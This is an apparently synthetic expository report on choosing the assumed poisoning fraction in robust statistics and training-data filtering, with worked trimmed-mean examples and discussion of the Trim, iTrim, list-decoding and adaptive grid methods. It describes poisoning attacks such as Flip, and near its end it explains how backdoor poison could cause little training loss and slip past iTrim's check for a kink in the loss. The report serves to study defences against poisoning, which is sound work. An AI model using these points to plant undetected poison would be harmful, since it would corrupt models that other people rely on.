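# Choosing an assumed poisoning fraction in robust learning and pretraining data filtering

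## The assumed fraction and the kinds of corruption it describes

Robust learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with data when an unknown share of it is wrong. The errors may be accidental, such as faulty sensor readings or mistyped entries, or they may be poisoned samples, which are training examples that someone has inserted or altered to change what a model learns. The field dates from the 1960s, when the statisticians John Tukey and Peter Huber began studying how estimates behave when a few observations do not belong with the rest. Most of its methods require the user to state beforehand how much of the data may be bad, which the user usually does not know.

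The true fraction, α, is the share of the data that is corrupt. The assumed fraction, β, is the share that the user sets the method to withstand. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, write the usual guarantee in terms of both. If β is at least α, the method's estimate is within a distance f(β) of the truth, where f is a known function that grows with β, so overestimating α loosens the guarantee. For the mean of a high-dimensional Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with unit variance, f(β) is of the order of β√log(1/β). If β is smaller than α, the error can be arbitrarily large.

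A figure such as β = 1% also needs a definition of the kinds of corruption it covers. Random typing errors in 1% of the data are a much milder problem than corruption of the same 1% chosen by an opponent who has read the whole dataset.

### What an adversary may do to a fixed dataset

The literature models corruption as the work of an adversary, an imagined opponent who makes the worst errors the rules allow. A guarantee against those errors also covers accidental errors of the same extent, so it applies even when there is no real opponent.

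The oldest corruption model is Huber contamination, from 1964. Each sample comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − α and from some other distribution Q with probability α, so the data follow the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ. The adversary may pick any Q, but must do so without seeing the sample, and cannot alter the clean points. The bad points are also independent of one another, which makes this the weakest of the three models defined in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023). Because α is a probability and not a cap, the number of corrupted samples equals α times the sample size only in expectation, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out. With 1,000 samples and α = 1%, the average is ten bad samples, but about one such dataset in twenty will have sixteen or more. A β that has to cover the actual count must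 therefore be somewhat larger than α.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) takes a stronger adversary as its standard case. The adversary inspects all n clean samples, removes up to αn of them, and puts arbitrary points in their place. This is replacement, or "strong contamination". To illustrate why the power to remove samples matters, the paper describes a family of distributions in which only one value ever repeats, and that value is the mean. With clean data, one can find the mean by waiting for a repeat. But if the repeating value makes up a share α of the data, the adversary can delete every copy, which removes all information about the mean.

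Insertion lies in between. The adversary may look at the clean data and add to it, but may delete nothing. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, set out the count: h good observations plus n − h arbitrary ones give a corrupted fraction of (n − h)/n. The denominator is the enlarged dataset, so 100 bad samples added to 900 good ones make 10%, not 11%. Someone who publishes web pages in the hope that a crawler will collect them is mostly in this position, since they can add text but cannot take down anyone else's. (Someone who edits existing pages is closer to replacement.)

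An adversary who has seen the data mostly does not call for a larger β than one who has not. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that for each type of corruption the two are equally powerful, provided that the method can draw a larger sample and then run on a random subset of it. The fraction stays the same but the method needs more data, so the result mainly helps people who can get it. Their upper bound on the larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original sample size, so a method that needed 1,000 samples could need about a trillion, before constants. For one task they cite, testing the mean of a Gaussian when the adversary inserts points, the known lower bound grows as the power 4/3, which would turn 1,000 samples into roughly 10,000. They also report later work that found a task, on an infinite domain, where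 no finite sample is enough against an inserting adversary who has seen the sample, although a finite sample is enough against one who has not.

All of these models apply one rate to the whole dataset, but real datasets come from sources of very different quality. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, give every sample its own probability of corruption and assume that the user knows these probabilities to within a constant factor. For the mean of bounded data, they found that averaging only the samples with corruption rates below a cut-off does as well as any other method, up to constants. The cut-off balances the error from having fewer samples against the error from including samples that are more likely to be corrupted.

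### When the data arrive in rounds

In each round of reinforcement learning, a learner observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Its choice may also affect the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the learner has observed. Regret is how much less reward the learner receives than the best policy would have received over the same rounds. The bandit problem is the simplest version of reinforcement learning. It has a single state, and the learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions and sees only the reward of the action it took.

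Here theorists usually replace the fraction with a corruption budget C, the total corruption over all rounds. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018), the adversary sees every action's reward for the current round and the learner's probability of choosing each action, then alters the rewards before the learner draws its action. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, study a stronger adversary, who alters the reward after seeing the action. The order matters because many algorithms divide an observed reward by the probability of choosing that action, to compensate for how rarely they try it. An adversary who waits until the learner draws an action that had a 1% probability can shift the reward estimate by 100 for each unit of budget.

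If each corrupted round counts as one, the conversion is α = C/T, where T is the number of rounds, so a budget of 100 over 10,000 rounds is 1%. This conversion fails under other ways of counting. Di and Gu add up the sizes of the changes, each at most 1, so the same budget would allow a change of 0.01 in every round, which would corrupt all of the data. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) distinguishes between summing the change to the action the learner took and summing the largest change to any action in each round. The same attack can have a different C under each sum.

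Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, use C for the number of corrupted episodes, where an episode is a run of a fixed number of steps after which the environment resets. In a corrupted episode, the adversary may change both the rewards and how actions lead to new states. T is the total number of steps, so C/T understates the fraction of episodes that are corrupted. With 10,000 episodes of 20 steps each and 100 corrupted episodes, that fraction is 1%, but C/T is 0.05%. C limits how many episodes the adversary can corrupt but not which ones, so the corruption may all fall in the opening episodes, when standard algorithms do the exploring they later rely on.

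### Why half is the limit

The breakdown point of a method is the largest corrupted fraction at which its error is still bounded. (Many authors define it as the smallest fraction at which the error is no longer bounded, which differs by 1/n in a sample of n points.) The ordinary average has a breakdown point of zero, because a single extreme point can move it arbitrarily far. The median's error stays bounded as long as fewer than half of the points are corrupted.

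No reasonable method does better, and an example from *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) helps explain why. Take the numbers 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, together with the same three numbers plus some huge λ. Nothing in the sample indicates which three are the real data. To turn this into a proof, start from a clean dataset that contains each of the three numbers twice. An adversary who controls half the data could move one copy of each number up by λ, or one copy of each down by λ. The two corrupted datasets are identical except that one lies λ higher. Suppose the method is translation-equivariant, meaning that adding a constant to every data point adds the same constant to the estimate. Its estimates for the two datasets then differ by λ, so at least one is λ/2 or more away from its estimate on the clean data, and the adversary can make λ as large as they like.

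Likewise, a dataset drawn half from distribution P and half from distribution Q looks the same whether P is the true distribution and Q the poison, or the reverse.

The ways around the limit all rely on something besides the suspect data. A method that always returns the same value never breaks down, which is why *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) compares breakdown points only among equivariant methods. Davies and Gather note that knowing the range in which the answer must lie also raises the breakdown point to 1. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that estimation is in general impossible when every sample has a corruption rate of at least one half, but a small trusted set can make it possible even if nearly all the other data is bad.

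A bounded error can still be serious. Klooster and Nielsen show that the median, though robust, does not converge on the true centre when the contamination is lopsided. Suppose that 10% of the data sit far out on the high side of a Gaussian. The median of all the data then falls at the 55.6th percentile of the clean data, about 0.14 standard deviations too high, and collecting more data of the same kind does not correct this. Some standard tools also break down when well under half the data are corrupted. The interquartile range, a common measure of spread, breaks down at a quarter.

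### Why the data do not reveal α

In general, we cannot estimate α first and then set β to match. Luo and Gao (2024) explain in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* that the data do not determine α, because Huber's model puts no restriction on Q, which may or may not resemble the clean distribution. In the extreme case where Q equals P, the mixture is P whatever α is.

That case does no harm, since poison identical to clean data changes nothing. Jain and colleagues give an example that does cause harm. Suppose that nine tenths of the observations are 0 and one tenth are 21. The data could be clean, with a true mean of 2.1. Or every genuine value could be 0, making the true mean 0, and an adversary with slightly more than a tenth of the data could have supplied all the 21s. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge, such as how widely genuine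 values spread.

Assuming that the clean data are Gaussian narrows the gap but does not close it. Diakonikolas and Kane take two Gaussians whose means differ by an amount proportional to α and contaminate each differently so that the resulting mixtures are identical. For α = 5% in one dimension, the means can differ by about 0.13 standard deviations and still be indistinguishable, even with an infinite sample.

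Data can sometimes establish a lower bound on α, but data alone cannot establish an upper bound. If 2% of recorded human heights exceed four metres, at least about 2% of the records are wrong. But Luo and Gao observe that Huber's models are nested, so any distribution that fits 1% contamination also fits 5%, with the other four percentage points made up of bad samples that look good. The upper bound is the one that matters for safety, because the guarantee requires β to be at least α.

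Counting the bad samples by inspection also fails when each sample has many coordinates. A typical draw from a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions lies about 100 units from the mean. An adversary can place 1% of the points at that same distance, all in one direction, and move the average by one unit without making any single point unusually far out. Diakonikolas and Kane write that outliers in high dimensions cannot be identified individually even when they move the mean considerably.

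### Poison present, poison assumed, data removed

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, often hundreds of millions of documents, mostly from the public web. A developer worried about poisoned documents can first run a filter, which typically gives each document a suspicion score and discards those above a cut-off. The filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents it removes, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean documents it removes.

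The removal fraction, the share of the corpus that a filter discards, is a different number from both α and β, although people often treat all three as the same. They differ even in textbook statistics. The trimmed mean that Jain and colleagues describe removes a share β of the samples from each end, because the bad samples could all be at either end. When set to withstand 5% corruption, it discards 10% of the data, whether or not any of the data are corrupted.

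When filtering documents, the fraction removed can be much larger than either α or β. Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 500 poisoned ones, so α is 0.0005%. The developer doesn't know the true number and assumes 5,000, so β is 0.005%. A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate removes 450 poisoned documents and misses 50. It also removes about a million clean documents, so the removal fraction is about 1%, which is 2,000 times α and 200 times β. If the developer then trains on the remaining documents with a method that has its own assumed fraction, that second β must be at least the fraction of the remaining documents that are poisoned.

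## What a guess that is too low or too high costs

The guarantee f(β) loosens as β grows and fails altogether once β is below α. An overestimate therefore reduces accuracy somewhat, while an underestimate can destroy it. This difference favors overestimating when in doubt, which is sound advice for some data but quite bad for others.

For the mean of a high-dimensional Gaussian, the guaranteed error bound grows as β√log(1/β), where β is the assumed poisoning fraction. Ignoring the constant factor, this is about 0.02 standard deviations at β = 1%, 0.09 at 5% and 0.25 at 20%, so assuming 5% when the true fraction is 1% makes the guarantee about four times looser than necessary. According to *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018), no method can guarantee a better order, even with an infinite sample, for the wider class of distributions that have unit variance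 in every direction and tails about as thin as a Gaussian's. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that for a one-dimensional Gaussian, the median's extra error is proportional to the corrupted fraction, with no logarithmic factor.

These figures rely on the clean data having thin tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) also covers the case where we know only that the data's variance is bounded in every direction. The error is then of order √β, or 0.10, 0.22 and 0.45 at the same three values of β. No method does better on the worst distributions of this type, as *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) points out. Assuming 5% instead of 1% only about doubles this error bound, but the bound is already weak at 1%.

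These are all upper bounds on the error under the worst possible attack. The actual error can be much lower, and it doesn't always rise with β.

### A trimmed mean worked by hand

*Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) calls the trimmed mean one of the most classical tools in robust statistics. It is also simple enough that we can work out by hand what happens when the share cut from each end is wrong.

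The example dataset has 950 draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, plus 50 poisoned samples, all at 10, so α is 5%. The table gives the average result for four sizes of cut. It also gives results for an exponential distribution with mean 1, a common model for waiting times in which most values are small and a few are large.

| Cut from each end | Gaussian with 5% poison (true mean 0) | Clean exponential (true mean 1) | Exponential with 5% poison (true mean 1) |
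|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 2% | 0.36 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

In the Gaussian case, the 2% cut removes the 20 highest samples, which are all poison, and leaves 30 poisoned samples that add 300 to the total. It also removes the 20 lowest samples, which are genuine and average about −2.4, so the total rises by another 48. Dividing 348 by the 960 remaining samples gives a mean of 0.36.

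The 5% cut removes all the poison, but the estimate is still 0.11 too high because the cut also removes 50 genuine low values and no genuine high ones. A 20% cut removes 200 genuine values from the bottom and 150 from the top. The imbalance is still 50 samples, but it shifts the estimate less because the values near the cuts are much less extreme. Cutting further eventually leaves only the median, which is still about 0.07 too high.

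If the 50 poisoned samples move from 10 to 1,000, the result with a 2% cut jumps from 0.36 to about 31, and it keeps growing as the poison moves further out. A 2% cut is below α, so no guarantee limits this growth. With a 5% or 20% cut, the result does not change.

The larger cut does cost some precision. If the Gaussian data are clean, a 20% cut makes the random error of the estimate about 7% larger than that of the plain average. That is equivalent to losing about 13% of the samples, although the cut discards 40% of them. So in this example overestimating α fourfold costs a little precision and does not increase the bias. (It slightly reduces it.)

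In an exponential distribution, by contrast, the top 5% of values average about 4 and make up a fifth of the total, while the bottom 5% average about 0.025 and make up almost nothing. Cutting 5% from each end therefore lowers the estimated mean from 1 to 0.89, and cutting 20% from each end lowers it to 0.76, even though the data contain no poison. More data from the same distribution would not help, because the method would still discard large values that belong in the mean.

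With 5% poison added to the exponential data, the 5% cut gives the best of the four results, 0.05 too high. The 20% cut gives a result 0.17 too low, which is still much closer to the truth than not trimming at all.

### Trimming while fitting a model

Regression fits a formula that predicts a number, such as the right dose of a drug, from other facts about each case. A record is suspicious if it has a large residual, which is the gap between the recorded value and the model's prediction. We can't simply remove the highest and lowest doses, because a high dose may be correct for a heavy patient. The poison also affects the residuals, because it affects the model used to calculate them.

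Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, proposed a defence called Trim that alternates between the two. They count poison as a share of the clean data instead of the whole, so 1,000 clean records plus 40 poisoned ones is 4% in their terms and 3.8% as this report defines α. Percentages for Trim below follow their count. If the user correctly assumes 4%, Trim works as follows:

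1. Pick 1,000 of the 1,040 records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residuals of all 1,040 records under that model.
3. Keep the 1,000 records with the smallest residuals and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error on the kept records stops changing.

A record that drops out in one round can come back in the next. The process always ends, and in the experiments it took a few dozen rounds at most.

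This should work because the 1,000 clean records are one of the subsets that Trim could choose. The best subset, with its own best model, therefore has a total squared error no larger than the clean records have with theirs. At least 960 records in the best subset are clean, since there are only 40 poisoned ones. So the model's average squared error on those 960 is at most 1,000/960, or about 1.04, times the average error of a model trained only on the clean records, measured on all 1,000. With 20% poison the factor is 1.25.

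This argument applies to the best subset, and Trim may settle on a worse one. It also requires the assumed rate to be high enough. If the user tells Trim to keep 1,020 records, at least 20 of them will be poisoned. Finally, the argument doesn't limit the error on the clean records that Trim drops, and those are the records on which an overestimate does harm.

Jagielski and colleagues tested Trim on data about drug doses, loans and house prices, with 4% to 20% poison. The resulting model's error was never more than 1% higher than that of a model trained on clean data. But they gave Trim the true amount of poison. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, objected that no real defender knows this number, and measured what happens when the defender's estimate is wrong.

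They used versions of the same three datasets and an attack they call Flip. The attacker takes realistic records and changes the value to be predicted to the opposite end of its allowed range, so a patient who needs a very low dose appears to need the highest. They added these records at a rate of 4%, ran Trim with assumed rates of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10%, trained models on what was left and measured the error on separate test data. On average, the error was lowest at the true rate of 4% and higher on both sides. Trim left some of the poison in when the assumed rate was too low, and when it was too high, Trim removed genuine records and the remaining data no longer resembled the test data.

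This is similar to the exponential example. Once the poison is gone, Trim removes the genuine records with the largest residuals. These are the cases that the model fits worst, such as patients with unusual needs.

One of the datasets concerns warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause bleeding if the dose is too high and allow clots if it is too low. Fifty-nine contributors supplied the data, an average of 1.7% each, so Müller and colleagues tested what one malicious contributor could do with 2% poison. Across seven types of model, the median error in the predicted dose rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by about a fifth. Underestimating the poisoning fraction by two percentage points can therefore make predictions much worse, at least if the model has no other protection.

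### Whether to overestimate when in doubt

The best formal argument for the advice concerns hypothesis testing, where the task is to decide which of two known distributions produced the data. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) considers someone who knows only that α lies in a range. In the worst case, no choice of β is better than the top of that range.

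But the loss can be large. In one example, there are three possible outcomes. The third occurs twice in a million samples under distribution P and never under Q, while the other two have almost the same probabilities under both. An adversary who can shift one millionth of the probability between outcomes can make the third occur once in a million under both P and Q, so it no longer helps to tell them apart. An adversary limited to 0.9 millionths can bring the two rates no closer than 1.1 and 0.9 per million, so the third outcome is still informative.

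In this example, if the true fraction is 0.9 millionths, overestimating it by about a tenth and designing the test for one millionth multiplies the number of samples needed by roughly 160.

Guessing too low is worse. A test designed for 0.9 millionths counts every appearance of the third outcome as evidence for P. If the adversary can shift one millionth, the outcome turns up under Q slightly more often than the test allows for, and this excess outweighs the other evidence. As the sample grows, the test becomes nearly certain to choose P when the answer is Q.

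Vallinayagam and colleagues chose this example to be as sensitive as possible, and they prove that sufficiently small increases in α (of the order of α²) change the required sample by at most a constant factor. Still, an error of a tenth in β is much smaller than most users could hope for. The example mainly shows that even a slightly cautious β can substantially increase the required sample.

The case for overestimating also depends on a single bad sample being able to do unlimited damage. It can with a plain average or least-squares regression, but not if the values must lie in a fixed range. For example, if every value is between 0 and 1, and 3% of the samples are poison that the method failed to remove, they can shift the average by at most 0.03.

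When the data have a bounded range, overestimating the poisoning fraction can easily be a worse mistake than underestimating it. Suppose we want to know how often a rare event happens, and 2% of the genuine records are 1 while the rest are 0. An attacker who supplies 1% of the data, all 1s, raises the estimate from 2% to about 3%. A user who assumes 5% corruption and trims 5% from each end removes every 1, genuine or not, and concludes that the event never happens.

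Some methods instead use the penalty to limit the influence of bad samples. Huber regression penalises small residuals by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size, and it doesn't require an assumed corrupted fraction. In the warfarin experiment, its error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. But when Jagielski and colleagues tested it against poison they had optimised to resemble genuine data, it sometimes did worse than ordinary regression, with an error 3.28 times higher in one case.

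The effect of setting β too high also depends on whether the method must discard samples or is only allowed to. The trimmed mean and Trim always discard a set share, even from clean data. The method in *Robust Moment-Based Estimation via Spectral Gradient Reweighting* (2026) instead gives each of the N samples a weight, and β only sets the largest weight that a sample may have, 1/((1 − β)N). Equal weights always satisfy this limit, so a high β allows the method to ignore more samples without forcing it to. The part of its error bound that depends on β still grows, roughly in proportion to √β when β is small.

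Overestimating the poisoning fraction is a good choice when bad samples can do unlimited damage and the clean data are roughly symmetric with thin tails. It should also be less risky with a method that can discard less than its limit. Overestimating is a poor choice when the values are bounded and the important information is in a small or unusual part of the data. In intermediate cases, such as the poisoned exponential, a moderate overestimate usually beats doing nothing but loses to a good guess. Müller and colleagues report a similar result on 26 datasets. They set Trim to 14% because a defender would rather guess too high, and this reduced the damage. But iTrim, a variant that searches for the rate, did better, especially when the true rate was well below 14%.

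### When half or more of the data may be corrupt

Raising β only works up to one half. Beyond that, the corrupt data can include an imitation as large as the real data, and a method that has to give a single answer can't tell the two apart. A list-decodable learning method instead gives several answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extended this approach to high-dimensional problems with mostly corrupt data.

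A short list of candidate answers should be enough because poison that resembles the genuine data can't move the answer far, while poison that differs a lot forms a separate group, whose answer the method can report as another candidate. If a tenth of the data are genuine, an adversary can fit in about nine imitations of the same size, so about ten candidates should be enough. Charikar and colleagues prove that the list needs only about 1/(1 − α) candidates, where 1 − α is the genuine share of the data.

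Their algorithm first fits a separate answer to each sample, under a constraint that keeps all the answers within a small region. Poisoned samples can affect the others only by distorting the shape of that region. The algorithm detects and removes those that distort it a lot. It then groups the remaining answers into clusters and reports one candidate for each.

The candidates are not very precise. If the genuine data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the best candidate is within a distance on the order of σ√(log(2/(1 − α))/(1 − α)) of the true mean. With a tenth of the data genuine, this is about 5.5σ, ignoring constant factors. An estimate this rough would be nearly useless in one dimension, but in 10,000 dimensions, where a typical genuine sample can lie 100σ from the mean, it narrows down the mean's location considerably.

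Overestimating the corruption still weakens the guarantee here. Planning for 99% corruption instead of 90% raises the number of candidates needed from ten to about 100 and makes the bound on the best candidate's error about four times larger.

The user needs information from outside the suspect data to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues suggest using a small set of samples that someone has verified as genuine. The number required grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so even a list of 100 needs few. For some problems, a single trusted sample is enough, provided it comes from the clean distribution.

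An answer chosen from a list can be no more accurate than the list itself. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) reports that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, so the answers chosen with trusted samples also had large errors. As of 2025, it was still an open question how best to combine a few trusted samples with many untrusted ones.

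## Letting the data choose the fraction, and what this cannot certify

We cannot learn α from the data alone, but we can often tell that a particular β is too low. Suppose we run the same method with β set to 1%, 2% and 4%. If 1% is high enough, so are the other two, and all three answers should be close to the truth and therefore to one another. If they are far apart, 1% was too low.

For many problems, this is enough to build an adaptive method, meaning one that performs nearly as well as a method given the true fraction. However, the user still can't determine how accurate the answer is.

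### Comparing answers across a grid

Jain and colleagues turned this comparison into a general procedure. It is a form of Lepski's method, which the statistician Oleg Lepski introduced in the early 1990s for cases where the best setting depends on something unknown. The procedure works with any estimator that has a guarantee f(β):

1. Choose a grid of values for β, each a fixed multiple of the one before, with the estimator's breakdown point as the highest.
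2. Run the estimator once at each value.
3. For each β, check whether its answer lies within f(β) + f(β′) of the answer at every larger value β′.
4. Keep the smallest β that passes, and report its answer.

The limit in step 3 is the furthest apart that two answers can be if each is within its guaranteed distance of the truth.

Suppose that f(β) = 5β and the grid has five values, each double the last.

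| β | f(β) | Estimate | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 3.0 | No: 0.60 from the next estimate, limit 0.15 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 2.4 | No: 2.25 from the next estimate, limit 0.30 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.15 | Yes: 0.05 and 0.10 from the larger two, limits 0.60 and 1.00 |
| 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Yes: 0.05 from the next estimate, limit 1.20 |
| 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.05 | Yes: there is no larger value to compare |

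The procedure keeps 0.04 and reports 0.15.

The error is at most 3f(α). To prove this, let μ be the true value, x(β) the answer at β, and β* the value of β that the procedure keeps. Assume for now that α is on the grid.

1. For every β above α, x(β) and x(α) are both within their guaranteed distances of μ, so they are at most f(β) + f(α) apart. This means that α passes the test, so β* is at most α.
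2. Because β* also passes, x(β*) is within f(β*) + f(α) of x(α). That is at most 2f(α), since f grows with β.
3. x(α) is within f(α) of μ, so x(β*) is within 3f(α) of μ.

The factor of 3 allows for cases where β* is below α and poison has affected the answer. Poison can get past the comparison only if it moves the answer by a modest amount. Suppose α is 0.04 and the true value is −0.05, but the estimate at 0.02 is 0.40 instead of 2.4. This is close enough to the estimates at the three larger fractions to pass, so the procedure keeps 0.02 and reports 0.40. The error is 0.45, which is below 3f(α) = 0.60.

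A variant of the procedure reduces the factor to 2. It draws an interval around each answer, extending f(β) to either side. Starting with the largest β, it keeps adding intervals as long as they all share a point. In the example, the intervals for 0.16, 0.08 and 0.04 all contain the range from −0.05 to 0.35, while the interval for 0.02 runs from 2.3 to 2.5 and does not overlap it. Any point in the shared range can be the answer. Jain and colleagues prove that no rule based only on these answers and f can guarantee a factor below 2. They also give the weaker version because it needs only the distances between pairs of answers, whereas finding a point common to many high-dimensional balls can be hard.

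α usually falls between two grid values, and the guarantee then holds with the next value up in place of α. A grid that doubles at each step gives an error of at most 3f(2α), and one with 10% steps gives at most 3f(1.1α). Covering the range from 0.49 down to 0.001 takes ten runs with doubling and 66 with 10% steps. The grid also has to stop above zero, so the guarantee for perfectly clean data is three times f at the lowest grid value.

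### Looking for a kink in the training loss

Jain and colleagues prove this for estimating a distribution or its parameters, and leave regression as an open question. Müller and colleagues had already proposed a different kind of search for regression, which chooses the rate for Trim, the defence that repeatedly refits a model to the records with the smallest residuals.

The usual way to choose a setting like the assumed poisoning fraction is to try several values and keep the one with the lowest error on data held back from training. That doesn't work here, because the held-back data may contain poison too. iTrim instead uses the training loss, the model's average error on its own training records. It runs Trim at evenly spaced assumed poisoning rates from zero up to a maximum, fits a model to the remaining records each time, and looks at how the loss changes.

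The loss falls whenever Trim removes badly fitting records, poisoned or not, so the lowest loss does not identify the poisoned fraction. A kink in the curve of loss against assumed rate is more useful. In the warfarin data with 4% poison, the loss fell by several orders of magnitude as the assumed rate rose from zero to 4%, then hardly changed up to 10%. Error on separate clean test data was also lowest at 4%.

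iTrim takes the first rate at which the loss differs from the loss at the previous rate by less than a threshold. The threshold isn't delicate. With all values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Müller and colleagues found that anything from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about equally well, and they chose 0.001.

As published, iTrim slightly overestimates the poisoning fraction. If 4% of the data is poisoned and the candidate rates rise in steps of 2%, the first small change is between 4% and 6%, and iTrim returns the higher rate, 6%. It also never returns zero, even on clean data. With six evenly spaced rates from 0% to 14%, the lowest it can return is 2.8%.

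The test in which iTrim did better than Trim fixed at 14% covered 26 datasets, seven types of model, and poison rates from 0% to 10%. On the warfarin data with 2% poison, iTrim brought the median error in the predicted dose down to 8.51, almost the same as with clean data. None of the seven models was more than about 3% worse than when trained on clean data. A run took 1.6 minutes on average.

This relies on the poison causing a very high loss. The tests used poison from Flip, which reverses values, and the model fits those reversed values extremely badly. Poison that fits only a little worse than genuine records would produce a gentle slope instead of a kink, and iTrim could stop while much of it remained.

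Some poison may cause almost no loss. Müller and colleagues also tried an older attack that puts its records at extreme combinations of inputs, where few genuine records lie. A neural network could fit these along with the real data, and 10% of such poison raised its error only from 0.051 to 0.055. This is a failure for an attacker who wants to increase the error, but it is close to what someone planting a backdoor wants. A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The model can learn the trigger and still fit everything else, so there may be no kink to find.

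### What the comparison needs to know

The grid procedure requires no assumption about what poison looks like, but it does require f. Published guarantees often give f only up to a constant factor, and that constant can change the result considerably. Suppose the correct function in the worked example is 5β, but the user has a proof only for 50β. The limits are then ten times as wide, the estimate at 0.02 passes, and the procedure reports 2.4. With 60β, the estimate at 0.01 also passes, and the procedure reports 3.0. If f is too small instead, ordinary differences between the estimates fail the test, and the procedure may keep a needlessly large β.

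Sometimes f depends on the quantity the user wants to estimate. Jain and colleagues give the example of a random graph in which every pair of nodes is connected with the same probability. An adversary controls the connections of some nodes, and the user wants to estimate the probability, which also affects the guaranteed error. They first run the estimator at the highest β it can withstand, then use the rough answer to calculate an upper bound on f. The rough answer is accurate enough for the final error to be nearly as small as if f had been known from the start.

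This kind of repair is impossible when both α and the variance of the clean data are unknown. Someone who knows either α or the clean data's standard deviation σ can estimate the mean to within an error of order σ√α. If they know α, they can trim that fraction of the points from each end. If they know σ, they can keep removing the point furthest from the mean until the standard deviation of the rest is roughly σ.

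Suppose we know neither σ nor α for the earlier dataset, in which nine tenths of the values are 0 and one tenth are 21. If all the genuine values are 0, then σ is 0, and if the data are clean, then α is 0, so σ√α is 0 in both cases. Even if we allow the method an error of a large constant times σ√α, plus 1, it must answer within 1 of 0 in the first case and within 1 of 2.1 in the second, and no number is within 1 of both.

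The grid procedure fails here because it depends on every setting larger than a safe one also being safe. A setting with a high α and a low σ is neither larger nor smaller than one with a low α and a high σ. When the two give different results, comparing them gives no reason to prefer either.

### Why the answer comes without an error bar

Even when the procedure works, the user cannot calculate 3f(α), because it depends on α, which is unknown. In the worked example, the procedure returns 0.15. If α is 4%, the true value is within 0.20 of 0.15. But if α is 16%, the only guarantee is that the true value is within 0.80 of 0.05, so it could be as low as −0.75. The estimates and the answer are the same in both cases.

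Treating β* as an estimate of α and reporting 3f(β*) as an error bar would also be a mistake. The proof shows that β* is at most α, so the error bar may be too small.

A confidence interval is a range calculated from the data that contains the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. Luo and Gao proved that, for the mean of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the shortest possible interval that is valid for every α up to 5% has length of order 1/√log n + 1/√log(1/α), where n is the number of samples. If α is known, the length can be of order 1/√n + α. With a million samples and no corruption, the length is about 0.27 when α is unknown and 0.001 when it is known, up to constant factors. Halving the 0.27 would take 10²⁴ samples.

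The data in this comparison are clean, and the interval is long only because the user cannot rule out corruption of up to 5%. That 5% is an assumed fraction, so a user who wants an error bar still has to choose β.

Counting samples in the tails shows where the penalty comes from. Of a million draws from a Gaussian with mean 0, about 1,350 fall below −3. If the true mean were −0.1, with 5% poison disguising it, the genuine 95% would put about 1,770 samples below −3. An adversary who can only add samples cannot hide the extra 420, so the data rule out −0.1.

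A true mean of −0.01 is much harder to exclude. About 1,325 genuine samples would fall below −3, and poison could supply the missing 25. To rule it out, we would have to look about five standard deviations from the centre, where usually none of a million draws would fall. The same is true of 0.01, so a valid interval must usually include everything from −0.01 to 0.01, which makes it about five times as long as the ordinary 95% interval for clean data. More samples let us look further out, but Gaussian tails thin so quickly that the interval shrinks very slowly.

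This count also shows that 0.27 is not a realistic length for a million samples. Luo and Gao give a more detailed formula that includes the assumed fraction, β. For clean data, the length is of order 1/√n + β/√log(nβ² + e). With a million samples, that is about 0.019 for β = 5%, 0.006 for 1% and 0.002 for 0.1%. The formula still omits constants, but a lower ceiling on α clearly makes the interval much shorter. If the user can show that α is no more than about 1/√n, not knowing its exact value lengthens the interval by only a constant factor.

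The missing constants also affect which interval to use. When at most 5% of the data are poisoned, the median of a Gaussian can be off by at most about 0.066, plus sampling error. With a million samples, the median plus or minus 0.07 is therefore a valid interval, with length 0.14. The interval that Luo and Gao first construct for the 5% case shrinks at the best possible rate, but at this sample size it is about 0.9 long on clean data. The simple interval is better here, although it never gets much shorter than 0.13, however large the sample.

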